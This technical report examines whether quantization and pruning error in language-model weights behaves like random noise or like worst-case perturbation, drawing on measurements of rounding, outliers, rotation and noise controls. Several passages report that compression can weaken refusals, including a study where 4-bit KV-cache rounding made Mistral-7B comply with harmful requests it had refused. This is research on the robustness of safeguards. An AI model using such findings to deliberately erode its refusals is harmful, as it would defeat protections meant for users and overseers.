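# Whether quantization and pruning error resembles random or worst-case weight perturbation

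## What compression does to weights, and what random and worst-case mean

Compressing a language model means replacing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, with a version that takes up less memory. Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values, and pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Developers usually train and evaluate a model with 16 bits per weight. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), laptops and phones typically run a 4-bit copy, about a quarter of the size, which a third party has often made with a single command. The model that answers the user therefore differs in almost every weight from the one that passed the safety evaluation.

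Large models tolerate a good deal of random noise in their weights, but a change of the same size in a well-chosen direction can ruin them. A developer who wants refusals to survive compression has to decide whether to prepare for random error, by adding random noise during training, or for worst-case error, by searching for the most damaging change. Compression error might resemble neither, in which case both preparations could fail.

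### Compression as an error added to the weights

W is the original weights, Q(W) is the compressed weights decoded back into ordinary numbers, and E = Q(W) − W is the compression error. When a method compresses only the weights, its entire effect on the model's behaviour comes from E.

A quantizer divides each weight matrix into groups, often of 32 to 128 weights, and gives each group its own grid of evenly spaced allowed values. The distance between neighbouring values is called the step. Four bits allow 16 values, so a group whose weights run from −0.075 to 0.075 has a step of 0.01. Round-to-nearest replaces each weight with the closest allowed value. It turns a weight of 0.032 into 0.035, an error of +0.003, and no error in the group can exceed half a step, or 0.005. Because the group's smallest and largest weights determine the step, one outlier widens it for the whole group.

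Meller, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Same, Same But Different*, approximate such errors as independent draws from a uniform distribution centred on zero and one step wide, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.29 steps. Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, conclude from a similar analysis that removing one bit quadruples the expected squared error. Kaya measured the round-to-nearest error of the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits with groups of 64. In the median weight matrix, the norm of the error was about 9% of the norm of the weights. Zhou and colleagues' rule implies an error of about 0.6% at 8 bits with the same group size (own calculation).

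Round-to-nearest is the usual default because it produces the smallest possible squared error in the weights on a fixed grid, as *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains. This guarantee covers only the size of the error. Two errors of equal size can affect a model very differently, and round-to-nearest ignores what each weight does in the model.

In pruning, the error E is zero for each weight kept and minus the weight's value for each weight removed. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) uses magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest magnitude. Pruning error therefore always points partly towards zero, while random error does so only by chance.

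### Random and worst-case changes of equal size

Let f be a smooth score of the model's behaviour, such as its loss on some text or the gap in log-probability between refusing a request and complying with it. For small E, a Taylor expansion gives

f(W + E) − f(W) ≈ g·E + ½ EᵀHE

The gradient g lists how fast f changes as each weight moves. The Hessian H holds the curvature, which is how fast each of those rates changes as each weight moves. *Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) starts from this expansion to decide whether to round each weight up or down to the next allowed value. Several current compressors also minimise the expansion, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes.

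Let the error have a fixed length e, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the individual weights, and let N be the number of weights.

A random perturbation has a direction drawn without regard to f. Write it as E = e·u, where u is a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions in N dimensions. Since u and −u are equally likely, g·E averages to zero. The squares of u's N coordinates sum to one, so each averages 1/N, and the standard deviation of g·E is e‖g‖/√N, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The second-order term does not cancel this way and averages ½e² tr(H)/N, where tr(H)/N is the average curvature over all directions.

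The worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change of length e. To first order, it lies along the gradient and changes f by e‖g‖. To second order, it lies along the direction of greatest curvature and changes f by ½e²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

The two first-order effects differ by a factor of √N, which is about 55,000 for a model with 3 billion weights (own arithmetic). Even a random draw five standard deviations out, which occurs less than once in a million draws, has only about 0.009% of the worst-case effect. Earlier research on noise in classifier inputs found the same square-root scaling. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) cites results in which the ratio between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial noise grows as the square root of the input dimension.

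Errors can fall in a wide range between random and worst-case. Any error can be described by its alignment with the gradient, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. A typical random error has an alignment of about 0.00002, with either sign, and the worst case has an alignment of 1. An error with an alignment of 0.001 would have a thousandth of the worst-case effect and 55 times the effect of a typical random draw (own arithmetic), so neither label would fit it well. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) introduces the term "semi-random noise" for the worst perturbation within a randomly drawn subspace, though it applies the term to inputs. For weights, the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions has about √(m/N) of the full worst-case effect, or about 3% for 3 million dimensions out of 3 billion (own arithmetic).

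Another reference point, closer to what rounding produces, keeps the magnitude of every error and sets only the signs, so that each error pushes f the same way. If the gradient entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the errors are uniform within the step, and the two are unrelated in size, the effect is √(2/π) times √3/2, or about 69%, of e‖g‖ (own arithmetic). With random signs, the same magnitudes have an effect of only about e‖g‖/√N. Where a rounding error lies between random and worst-case therefore depends almost entirely on how its signs line up with the gradient, rather than on its magnitudes.

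| Change of length e | First-order effect | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | mean 0, standard deviation e‖g‖/√N | on average ½e² tr(H)/N |
| Real magnitudes, worst signs | about 0.69 e‖g‖ | no simple formula |
| Worst direction | e‖g‖ | ½e²λ |

The signs of the errors also affect the second-order term. Nagel and colleagues give an example with two weights, each with curvature 1 and an interaction of 0.5 between them, so the added loss is proportional to Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂. For two errors of size 1, this expression equals 3 if they have the same sign and 1 if they have opposite signs. It averages 2 over random directions of the same length (own arithmetic). Choosing the best signs for a whole layer is NP-hard, so compression methods approximate it.

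The literature also uses "worst-case" in another sense. Li and colleagues bound the largest output error that a given quantized or pruned network can make on any input from some set. They hold the weight change fixed and vary the input, whereas the comparison with random noise varies the weight change.

### How far the local expansion holds

A Taylor expansion is good for small changes, and 9% may not be small. Nagel and colleagues drop the higher-order terms, reasoning that the perturbation is not too large. They also drop the gradient term, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero in a network trained to convergence. To check the remaining second-order term, they rounded the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, in 100 random ways and found a clear correlation between the term and accuracy, even at 4 bits. Zhou and colleagues derive a linear relation between noise in the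 weights and noise in a network's last layer, but they assume the noise is much smaller than the weights.

Dropping the gradient term is safe only for the loss that training minimised. A model's tendency to refuse a certain kind of request is a different function of the weights, and its gradient need not be near zero where training ended. The first-order term can therefore be negligible for text prediction but still determine how compression changes refusals.

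Kaya's measurements can be used to test the quadratic expansion of the loss. Kaya built copies of the two models with weights W + aE, where E is the real 4-bit error and a is −1, ½, 1 or 2, and measured how much the negative log-likelihood per token rose on the original model's own harmless replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose by 0.144 at a = 1 and 0.131 at a = −1. These increases are nearly equal, as expected when the gradient is close to zero. A quadratic through those two values predicts increases of 0.038 at half the error and 0.563 at twice the error (own arithmetic), and Kaya measured 0.033 and 0.855. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same fit predicts 0.007 and 0.175, and Kaya measured 0.005 and 0.224. The expansion is therefore reasonably accurate up to the size of a real 4-bit error, but at twice that size it underestimates the increase by 34% for Qwen and 22% for Llama.

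The worst-case formula fails much sooner. If random errors typically move a refusal rate by one percentage point, the formula puts the worst case at 55,000 points, but a refusal rate cannot change by more than 100. The quantity e‖g‖ is best read as a slope multiplied by a length, because the behaviour changes as much as it can well before the error reaches its full length in the worst-case direction.

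Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of perturbation in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They moved the weights of chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions, and then by the same distances in directions an optimiser had chosen to do damage. In the random directions, task scores stayed almost flat and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.83 with noise of 0.0025 per weight, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006. In the chosen directions, every score was already at its worst value at the smallest distance they tried. The true worst case is at least as bad, since an optimiser may miss the worst direction.

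The likelihood of the same Qwen model changed smoothly under random noise, with no plateau or sudden drop. An expansion of the loss may therefore be accurate without predicting a collapse in task scores. The model's probabilities can also change even when its task score stays flat.

A yes-or-no decision flips when its margin, the model's preference for one option over the other, crosses zero. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as zero-mean Gaussian noise on that margin in models that compare two answers. Its formula for the flip rate transferred badly to some models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B with 4-bit round-to-nearest, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. The prediction was too low because decisions flipped at margins of three to five times the noise scale, where Gaussian noise would flip almost none.

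### The average over many draws and one fixed draw

The first-order term averages to zero over random errors, but higher-order terms need not, and a single random error still has a typical first-order effect of e‖g‖/√N. Since e/√N is the root-mean-square error per weight, this effect equals that error times the length of the gradient, and it does not vanish merely because a model has billions of weights. When √N is large, a random error has a far smaller effect than the worst-case error, but not necessarily a small one.

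The error in a compressed model's weights is fixed when the model is compressed, so everyone who downloads that copy gets the same error. Running more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the shift this error causes, but does not average the error away. Prompts whose gradients point in similar directions will shift together.

The accuracy from a single random rounding can be far from the average. Nagel and colleagues rounded the first-layer weights of ResNet18 100 times, with each weight going up or down partly by chance. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, averaged 52.06%, close to the 52.29% from round-to-nearest, but the standard deviation across roundings was 5.52 points. The best rounding reached 63.06%, and 48 of the 100 beat round-to-nearest.

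Rounding every weight up gave 0.10% accuracy, and so did rounding every weight down, which is no better than guessing among a thousand classes. The size of the error alone is unlikely to explain this. If weights lie evenly between grid points, stochastic rounding already produces an error √2 times as long as round-to-nearest does, without lowering average accuracy here, and rounding everything one way adds only another factor of √2 (own arithmetic). The main difference is that all the errors had the same sign. However, these percentages are a poor guide to language models, because that layer has fewer than 10,000 weights. √N is therefore below 100, and random draws come much closer to the worst case than they would among billions of weights.

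Chen and colleagues offer evidence that single random draws can also be harmless, at least for a pass-or-fail score that starts near its best value. They define a model's robustness by its expected score under Gaussian noise, and they report that one sample gave results comparable to those from many. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. From a hypothesis test, they conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the score at its best value at the noise scale they used. Up to a tenth of directions could still worsen the score.

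Round-to-nearest is deterministic, so the same weights always give the same error. Calling that error random can only mean that its effect falls within the range that random errors of the same size produce. Comparing its effect with the mean effect of those random errors is a different test, and a much easier one to fail, because an effect can differ clearly from the mean and still fall within the range.

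### What each matched control can show

A matched control is an artificial weight change of the same size as the compression error but with a different pattern. Researchers used this logic before anyone applied it to 4-bit chat models. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) examines whether scrambling the signs and positions of weights early in training does harm only because it adds noise. Combining signs and magnitudes from different points in training produced perturbations with roughly similar spread but substantially different accuracies, so the size of the noise alone could not explain the differences.

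Kaya's controls start from the real error E of each weight matrix W. A preliminary copy of the model stores W + E as ordinary 16-bit weights. The other copies are informative only if this one behaves like the true 4-bit model. The likelihoods of the two agreed to within 0.001 per token, and the first token of the reply matched on 100.0% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 99.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. The changes in the 4-bit model's behavior therefore come from the changed weights, and the low-precision arithmetic contributes little.

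The Gaussian control replaces each row of E, in every matrix, with noise of the same norm, which removes all structure within the row. The shuffle moves errors around within each group of 64, which breaks the link between each error and its weight. Every group keeps the same set of error values, so groups with a coarse step keep their larger errors. If shuffled errors acted like the real error and Gaussian noise did not, the likely cause would be the error magnitudes and their distribution over groups.

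Artificial noise can match the length of a compression error without doing the same harm. In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes) of four language models. In each matrix, the noise had the same length as 8-bit quantization error. It did about as much harm as quantization in the BLOOM family, whereas the LLaMA models lost significant performance. It made little difference whether the noise was Gaussian, uniform, or of constant size with random signs. But the models performed best when larger values received larger noise, and performance almost vanished when smaller values received larger noise. A Gaussian control that ignores this relation between the size of a value and the size of its noise can therefore do more or less harm than the error it stands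 in for.

The mirror image, W − E, reverses the sign of every entry of E and keeps its magnitude. In the expansion, this reverses the sign of g·E and leaves ½EᵀHE unchanged. Half the difference between the loss changes at W + E and W − E therefore gives the first-order term plus any higher odd-order terms, and half their sum gives the second-order term plus any higher even-order terms.

For the likelihoods above, the even part is 0.138 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.050 in Llama-3.2-3B, while Kaya's six random controls raise the loss by 0.164 and 0.066 on average (own arithmetic from Kaya's measurements). The effect of rounding error on the loss in these two models is therefore close to that of the random controls, at 16% and 25% smaller. A worst-case error of the same size would raise the loss far more. The comparison covers only the loss on harmless text, and a behaviour score with a sizeable gradient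 could respond differently.

We can test whether a change in behaviour comes from the first-order or second-order term by scaling the error E by a factor a and measuring the behaviour at weights W + aE. The first-order term, g·E, produces a change proportional to a, and the second-order term produces one proportional to a². If the change is proportional to a between −1 and 1, and so reverses sign when a does, then g·E is causing it.

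The mirror-image and scaling controls cannot distinguish a rounding error from a random one. If a fixed random draw has a first-order effect, that effect also reverses when the draw's signs are flipped and grows in proportion to its scale. The two controls establish that a shift comes from the direction of this particular error, rather than from the model's general response to any disturbance of that size. Measuring how often random draws produce shifts just as large requires many draws. Kaya made six per model and describes the resulting estimate of the distribution as rough.

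## Rounding in groups and the effect of outliers

Round-to-nearest uses no calibration data, so its error depends only on the weights in a group and the grid built from them. Whether that error looks like noise depends mainly on the grid's step size relative to the ordinary weights, and a single outlier can change that ratio.

### From a group of weights to its error

At 4 bits, round-to-nearest has 16 levels with 15 gaps between them, so the step is the range of the group's weights divided by 15. The method divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The compressed file stores these 4-bit numbers, plus a step and an offset for each group, and decoding turns them back into weights.

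The offset determines how small weights are rounded. *Starting Positions Matter* (Yun and Wong, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which the offset is a whole number, so zero is one of the levels whenever the group has weights of both signs. A grid with adjacent levels at −0.005 and 0.005, like the one in the earlier example, shifts by half a step under this rule. Every weight within half a step of zero, a range called the deadzone, becomes exactly zero, and its error is minus the weight.

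A symmetric grid has no offset. Its step is the largest magnitude in the group divided by 7, so the largest weight falls exactly on a level and has almost no error.

### The uniform-error model and its conditions

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) traces the model of independent, uniform errors that Meller and colleagues use to a 1948 analysis by Bennett, and gives two conditions for it. The step must be narrow enough that the density of the weights barely changes across it, and almost no weight may lie beyond the end of the grid, where the error can exceed half a step. A grid built from the group's own minimum and maximum automatically meets the second condition. Jokar describes the model as good at 4 bits but exact only for vanishingly small steps.

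Bell-shaped weights meet the first condition even when the step is fairly coarse. For Gaussian weights and a step of one standard deviation, the error's density differs from uniform by less than one part in a million. The model fails at a step of four standard deviations, because about 95% of the weights then fall in the deadzone and the error is mostly the weights with their signs reversed (own calculations).

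Saying that rounding errors are independent is a stronger claim than saying they are uniformly distributed. For example, two equal weights in a group always get the same error. The errors behave as if independent only when the weights have no fine structure on the scale of a quantization step. If many weights in a matrix lay on the same side of their nearest levels, their errors would have the same sign and add up.

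Yun and Wong describe two ways to simulate quantization during training. One rounds the values, which leaves a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training has to use an estimate instead. The other uses the uniform-error model, adding uniform noise one quantization step wide. Its gradients are exact, but how well it simulates quantization depends on how closely the real rounding error fits that model.

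### One group of 64 weights

A group of 64 Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1 typically has a range of about 4.8, say from −2.4 to 2.4. This gives a step of 0.32 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.09, so the error is about 9% of the norm of the weights. Kaya measured the same percentage in the median matrix of two chat models. Roughly 13% of the weights lie within 0.16 of zero and round to zero.

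Replacing one weight with 12 increases the range to 14.4 and the step to 0.96, three times its former width. The root-mean-square error rises to 0.28, so the error energy (the sum of the squared errors) rises ninefold. The 63 ordinary weights share five or six of the 16 levels, and about 37% of them become zero. The same outlier does more harm on a symmetric grid, because the grid also extends to −12, where its levels go unused. The step grows fivefold, the error energy rises 25-fold, and 61% of the ordinary weights become zero (own arithmetic).

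Measuring the error relative to the norm of the whole group understates its effect on the ordinary weights, because the outlier adds so much to the norm. On the grid with an offset, the error grows from 9% to 15% of the group's norm. The larger error is 28% of the norm of the ordinary weights alone.

### What the errors in a group have in common

The outlier enlarges the errors of the 63 other weights in its group. Error magnitudes within a group are therefore correlated, because they all scale with the same step, but the signs need not agree. The sign of a weight's error depends on which side of the nearest level the weight lies, and a wider step does not push the weights toward the same side. Under the uniform model, the group's typical first-order effect on behaviour triples and its average second-order effect rises ninefold, but the direction of the first-order effect is as unpredictable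 as before.

A noise control can fail to reproduce this pattern. Kaya's Gaussian noise matches the norm of the error in each row of a matrix, but not in each group. Suppose a row has 32 groups, and one of them contains an outlier like the one above. If each ordinary group has one unit of error energy and the outlier's group has nine, the row has 40 units, and row-matched noise gives every group 1.25. The outlier's group then gets about a seventh of its real error energy, and the others get 25% too much (own arithmetic).

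In the deadzone, where weights round to zero, each error equals minus the weight, so its sign is always opposite to the weight's. These errors remove the smallest weights, much as magnitude pruning does by design. In the group without an outlier, the removed weights hold about 0.1% of the weight energy and account for 13% of the error energy. With the outlier present, they hold 2.7% of the energy of the 63 ordinary weights and account for 36% of the error energy (own arithmetic).

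Although 4-bit rounding sets the weights in the deadzone to zero, it barely changes the overall size of the weights. Outside the deadzone, slightly more weights round away from zero than towards it, because weights become rarer with distance from zero. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found that rounding Qwen3-0.6B's weights to 4 bits in groups of 64 multiplied their total energy by 1.0131, while independent noise of the same size multiplied it by 1.0123. By this measure, rounding error in real weights is almost indistinguishable from independent noise.

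### Rotating before rounding

Developers can reduce the effect of an outlier by rotating the values before rounding them. A linear layer multiplies activations by weights, so applying matching rotations to both leaves its output unchanged. The usual rotation is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. Each rotated value is a signed sum of all the original values, divided by the square root of the number of values.

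In the example group, the weight of 12 adds either 1.5 or −1.5 to each of the 64 rotated values. These values have a range of about 7.1, the step is 0.47, and the error energy is a quarter of what it was without rotation. Undoing the rotation makes each weight's final error a signed sum of the 64 rounding errors, divided by 8. This error is therefore close to Gaussian, and rounding no longer sets all the small weights to zero.

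Jokar measures the effect of an outlier with the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root mean square. Doubling the crest factor quadruples the error energy relative to the group's energy. The crest factor cannot exceed the square root of the group size, so the limit for 64 weights is 8.

| Group of 64 | Range | Step | Root-mean-square error | Ordinary or rotated values rounded to zero | Crest factor |
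|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights | 4.8 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 13% | 2.4 |
| One weight replaced by 12 | 14.4 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 37% | 6.7 |
| Same group, rotated first | 7.1 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 6% | 2.0 |

By this report's own arithmetic, a Hadamard rotation lowers the crest factor from 3.7 to 1.9 and cuts the error energy by a factor of about 2.8 in Jokar's example of 16 values with one outlier. According to Jokar, some 4-bit releases have rotated weights, while the leading mixture-of-experts releases of 2025 and 2026 rely instead on small groups and on keeping sensitive matrices at higher precision.

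### Deletion and noise in activations

Activations have far more extreme outliers than weights, so they are a good place to see rounding error stop resembling noise. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations and compared the effect with that of artificial errors of the same size. They used one rounding step for all the values in a token's activation vector, so a group could contain thousands of values.

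The study's two controls were Gaussian noise with the same power as the real error, and the real error with its magnitudes kept but its signs drawn at random. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also split the real error into three parts and applied each alone: deadzone error, clipping error on values beyond the end of the grid, and grid error from ordinary rounding of all other values. The parts sum exactly to the full error, though their effects need not be additive.

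The damage was measured on tasks made of random tokens, so a model cannot solve them from its knowledge of language. In the induction task, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the retrieval task, it has to recall the value paired with a given key.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu first perturbed only the running vector that each block reads and updates. With 3-bit rounding, the median model kept 0.1% of its induction accuracy, compared with 68% with Gaussian noise and 70% when the signs of the rounding error were randomised. For retrieval accuracy, the figures were 0%, 22% and 19% respectively. Since randomising the signs left the error's magnitudes unchanged, the original signs must have caused most of the damage. As a growing share of the signs was redrawn, accuracy recovered steadily until it reached the level of the Gaussian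 control. They attribute the harmful pattern to the deadzone, where a wide rounding step sets many small values to zero.

They then rounded the input of every linear layer, which is closer to how developers deploy such models. The table gives the damage from deadzone error alone or Gaussian noise alone as a fraction of the damage from the real error. A value below 1 means the real error did more damage.

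| Setting and model | Induction, deadzone | Induction, noise | Retrieval, deadzone | Retrieval, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, no rotation, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 6 bits, no rotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 4 bits, full rotation, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 4 bits, full rotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 bits, full rotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
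| 4 bits, full rotation, Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

On induction, noise did about half as much damage as the real error without rotation, and 0.81 to 1.21 times as much with rotation. On retrieval, the real error did far more damage than noise of equal size in the single-point experiment. In the full setting without rotation, the real error was still worse than noise for Llama, but the two did about equal damage for Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama, noise also fell short of the real error's damage by as much with rotation as without it, so some harmful structure in the error survives rotation. At 4 bits without rotation, both models had already collapsed, so the ratios near 1 that Sathyanarayanan and Xu found there are weak evidence that noise and the real error are equally harmful.

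Stochastic rounding also tests whether the size or the structure of the error matters after a rotation. It makes the error zero on average but roughly doubles the error energy. Every score was worse than with round-to-nearest, on all four models and with all three random seeds, whereas stochastic rounding should have helped if bias in the rounding had caused the damage. Llama's retrieval accuracy was 52.0% without quantization, 43.7% with round-to-nearest and 36.4% with stochastic rounding. Across the models, retrieval fell a further 6 to 22 points and induction a further 2 to 6.

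The loss on ordinary text responded to error energy roughly as the quadratic expansion predicts. In the three models with a full rotation, switching to stochastic rounding multiplied the increase in loss by 2.3 to 2.5, whereas a purely second-order effect would have doubled it. These factors are calculated here from the reported perplexities, which are exponentials of the loss.

Rotated error can also do less damage than Gaussian noise. Without quantization, Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of 2,000 factual questions correctly. It lost 227 of these answers with the rotated 4-bit error, 242 when that error's signs were randomised and 506 with Gaussian noise, although the real error and the noise gave nearly the same perplexity. The signs no longer mattered here. The way the real error spread its magnitudes over the coordinates protected the answers, and the noise did not copy that spread. The gap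 was much smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 211 correct answers with the real error and 247 with noise.

In a fourth Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, one badly rotated layer input distorted the comparison between real error and noise. The rotation software could not handle the input's width, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated it in separate blocks, which left outliers behind. Noise then appeared to do 1.6 to 2.7 times as much retrieval damage as the real error. With a rotation across the full width, the ratio fell to between 0.85 and 0.96. When they rounded only the block-rotated input, the real error hurt perplexity more than noise did but hurt retrieval less. Perplexity rose from 7.35 to 10.28 with the real error and to 8.58 with noise, while retrieval fell by 4.3 points with the real error and by 10.0 with noise.

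### How much carries over to weights

These experiments perturbed activations, and ordinary 4-bit weight rounding has a much smaller deadzone than the rounding of unrotated activations. Without rotation, 93% to 98% of the values entering the last layer of each feed-forward block rounded to zero at 4 bits, and these values held 19% to 31% of the energy. After a full rotation, 19% to 22% rounded to zero, and they held only 0.5% of the energy. Khan and colleagues found that 15.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's weights round to zero at 4 bits in groups of 64. By this measure, 4-bit weights resemble the rotated activations, for which noise was a fair though imperfect substitute.

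Small groups also limit how extreme an outlier can be. The crest factor of 64 weights cannot exceed 8, whereas the unrotated activations had average crest factors of up to 47. A weight group with a strong outlier is still closer to the unrotated case, as are weights at 3 bits, where Khan and colleagues found that 35.3% rounded to zero. Both effects can increase with group size.

Activation error changes with every token, so its effects can partly average out over a long text, but weight error stays fixed. Showing that activation error matches noise therefore does not show that a particular weight error leaves a given behaviour unchanged.

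Sathyanarayanan and Xu added 4-bit weights in some runs, using GPTQ, a compression method that uses calibration data. This lowered retrieval by a further 5.5 to 6.6 points on three models, while perplexity rose by less than 0.4. On Qwen3-1.7B, retrieval improved and factual accuracy fell, which they could not explain. They replaced only the activation error with noise in these runs, so the results do not show whether the weight error did more harm than noise of equal size.

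A shared rounding step can also weaken refusals, at least when activations are rounded. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful AdvBench requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. In a separate test on the most sensitive layer, giving each channel (one coordinate of the cached vectors) its own step removed 76.9% of the flips from refusal to compliance that a shared step caused. Refusal in that model seems to depend on channels with a small range, and a step large enough for the outlier channels rounds these too coarsely. Separate steps helped less in the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Yi models, where they removed between 30% and 70% of the flips.

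### Weight rounding against noise in two small models

Khan and colleagues compared rounding error with Gaussian noise directly on the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They applied round-to-nearest with a symmetric grid to some copies and added Gaussian noise to others, matching the root-mean-square rounding error in every group of weights. The noise was therefore also larger in groups with outliers. Each copy answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders, and guessing would score 25%.

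| Model | Original | 4-bit rounding | Noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 35.1% | 38.6% and 33.4% |

In the larger model, noise reduced accuracy three times as much as rounding did. Only one noise draw covers all the questions, but a second draw gave a similar result on one of the four benchmarks, where the two draws scored 68.3% and 68.1% and rounding scored 79.9%. In the smaller model, rounding scored between the two noise draws, which differed by 5.2 points. One or two draws are too few to tell how unusual either rounding result is among random errors.

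The draws differed even more in how they failed. After rounding, Qwen3-0.6B chose option A 78% of the time, regardless of its content. This preference measured 0.53 on a scale where zero means equal use of the four letters, compared with 0.15 and 0.37 in the two noise draws. The questions that became unstable also varied between copies. Khan and colleagues scored each question by how often reordering its options changed the answer, and the scores from the two noise draws had a correlation of 0.15. Two random errors of the same size can therefore produce similar average accuracy while affecting different questions.

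It remains unclear why rounding did so much less harm in the larger model. Khan and colleagues looked for a statistic of the weights that distinguished rounding from noise and found none. The errors themselves differ, but nobody has tested whether those differences explain the result. Rounding error never exceeds half a step on this grid, but about 8% of Gaussian errors with the same root mean square do. Rounding can turn a weight into zero but never reverses its sign, while noise of this size reverses the sign of about 3.5% of Gaussian weights (own arithmetic). Gong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that such differences matter, since their models did worst when small values received large noise.

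A symmetric grid also stores the largest weight in each group almost exactly, while random noise disturbs it as much as any other weight. This could matter if a model depends heavily on a few individual weights, sometimes called super weights. The closest evidence in Jokar's survey is about activations, where zeroing the outlier dimensions harms a model far more than zeroing the same number of random ones. An ordinary rounding error would still be small relative to such a weight, about 2% for the weight of 12 in the worked example. Clipping or deleting the weight would change it much more, but keeping it on the grid means that the other 63 weights in its group are rounded with the wider step.

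## Predicting the damage as if rounding errors were independent

If rounding errors were independent noise, their signs would not matter, and the size of the errors and the curvature of the loss would be enough to predict the damage. Two research groups have built predictors on this assumption and tested them on real compressed models. The predictions are usually good, but on one model with 32 billion parameters, 4-bit rounding did about five times the predicted damage, mostly because the errors in two columns of a single weight matrix lined up with the gradient.

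### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, predict the rise in perplexity from the size of the error in each layer. Let t_l be the norm of the error in layer l divided by the norm of that layer's weights. For small errors, the theorem states that

perplexity after compression ≈ original perplexity + Σ α_l t_l²

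The sum runs over the layers, and the constant α_l depends on the layer but not on the compressor. A layer with the 9% error that Kaya measured has a t² of about 0.008. Removing one bit doubles the error, which quadruples the layer's contribution to the damage.

The same constant should apply to every compressor, so Malinovskii and colleagues measure it with artificial noise. They add independent Gaussian noise to one layer, scaled to a chosen t, leave the other layers unchanged and record the rise in perplexity. They then fit α_l to the results from 15 noise levels. A second version uses random tokens instead of real text and measures the KL divergence between the original and altered models' token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

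They used these constants to decide how many bits each layer of Llama 3.1 8B should get. With an average of 3.25 bits and constants from random tokens, perplexity was 6.39. It was between 6.64 and 7.11, depending on the grid, when every layer got the same number of bits, and 5.61 without compression. Adding noise was therefore a way to find which layers real rounding would damage most. The theorem also accurately predicted the whole model's perplexity above about 3 bits, but its predictions diverged from the measurements below that.

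### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires perplexity to be a smooth function of the weights, with a local minimum at the original weights so that the first-order term vanishes. According to *Align, Then Correct* (2026), existing quantization methods also assume a gradient near zero. This assumption is needed even when the errors are small because, as *BARQ* (2026) points out, small errors limit the third-order remainder but do not remove the gradient term.

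Malinovskii and colleagues drop the assumption that the weights are at a local minimum for unbiased compressors, whose output averages to the original weights over many random runs. Their result holds only for the average over runs, because a single released copy keeps the first-order effect of its own random error.

The remaining, much stronger assumption is that different weights do not interact in the Hessian and that all weights in a layer have the same curvature. If this were literally true, curvature would be equal in every direction within a layer, so random and worst-case errors of the same length would do the same damage there.

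The formula can be accurate even if that assumption is false. The average damage from random errors of a given length depends only on the average curvature, which the noise measurements capture. The formula therefore only requires real rounding errors to behave like a typical random draw. This was likely in the Llama test, because the compressor applied a random Hadamard rotation before rounding, which makes the errors nearly Gaussian in the original weights.

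As evidence for equal curvature, Malinovskii and colleagues computed parts of the Hessian of OPT-125M, a small language model, for up to 1,800 weights at a time. The plots show a clear diagonal, meaning that interactions between weights are weak, but weak interactions can add up. If each pair of weights interacted at a thousandth of the strength of the diagonal, equal errors of the same sign in 1,800 weights would do 2.8 times the damage that the diagonal predicts. Across one of the model's full matrices of 589,824 weights, such errors would do about 590 times the predicted damage (own arithmetic). If the errors had random signs, the interactions would cancel on average.

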